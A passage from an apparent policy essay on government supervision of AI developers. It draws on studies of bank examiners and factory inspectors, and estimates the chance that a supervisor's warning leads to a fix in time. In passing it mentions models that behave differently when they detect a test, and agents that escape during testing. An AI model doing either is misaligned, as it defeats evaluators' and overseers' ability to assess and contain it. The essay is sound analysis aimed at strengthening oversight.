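Raising *p* may be cheaper than hiring more people. To prevent a loss, supervisors have to notice a problem and then get the company to deal with it in time. If they notice 80 per cent of problems but get only a quarter of those fixed in time, *p* is 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25). If firmer rules on escalation raised the share fixed in time to three-quarters, *p* would be 60 per cent, and supervision would break even if a billion-dollar failure would otherwise happen once every 15 years. If supervisors never acted on what they noticed, *p*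 would be zero, and the 100 salaries would be wasted however large the possible disaster.

### From banks and factories to AI developers

The studies of banks, plants and factories all suggest that companies behave better when officials oversee them in the right way. But the figures can't be applied to AI, because most of the researchers measured common harms, such as bad loans and workplace injuries, whereas the case for supervising AI developers depends mainly on rare disasters. A 9 per cent fall in ordinary injuries is weak evidence about whether an inspector would have prevented an explosion. Also, only the two banking studies examined anything like continuous supervision, while the others tested separate visits.

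Officials in the older industries also had experience to guide them. The Indian inspectors had a rough idea of which plants were dirty, and bank examiners eventually learn which loans went unpaid. An AI supervisor would have a much shorter record to learn from, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

The thrifts are the most encouraging comparison, because 250 outsiders with little local knowledge were enough to stop the extra risk from growing. The outsiders were probably effective because the thrifts' managers knew they were taking extra risk and now expected somebody to notice. Many risks at AI developers also come from managers' choices, such as how much of their agents' work to leave unreviewed, or whether to restart a test after an agent has escaped. Supervision is likely to work best on choices like these and less well on dangers managers don't know about, such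 as a hidden flaw in a model, because expecting scrutiny won't lead them to fix a flaw they are unaware of.

There are too few frontier developers to compare supervised companies with unsupervised ones, but supervisors could run experiments inside each company. They could choose at random which teams to examine closely, plant harmless faults for both the company's software and their own inspectors to find, and record how many led to a repair. After a year or two they would have a much better estimate of *p*, at least for the kinds of fault they had planted. Levine urged Congress in 2012 to build this sort of learning into its major programmes. It would be easiest in a new agency, which would have no habits to change.
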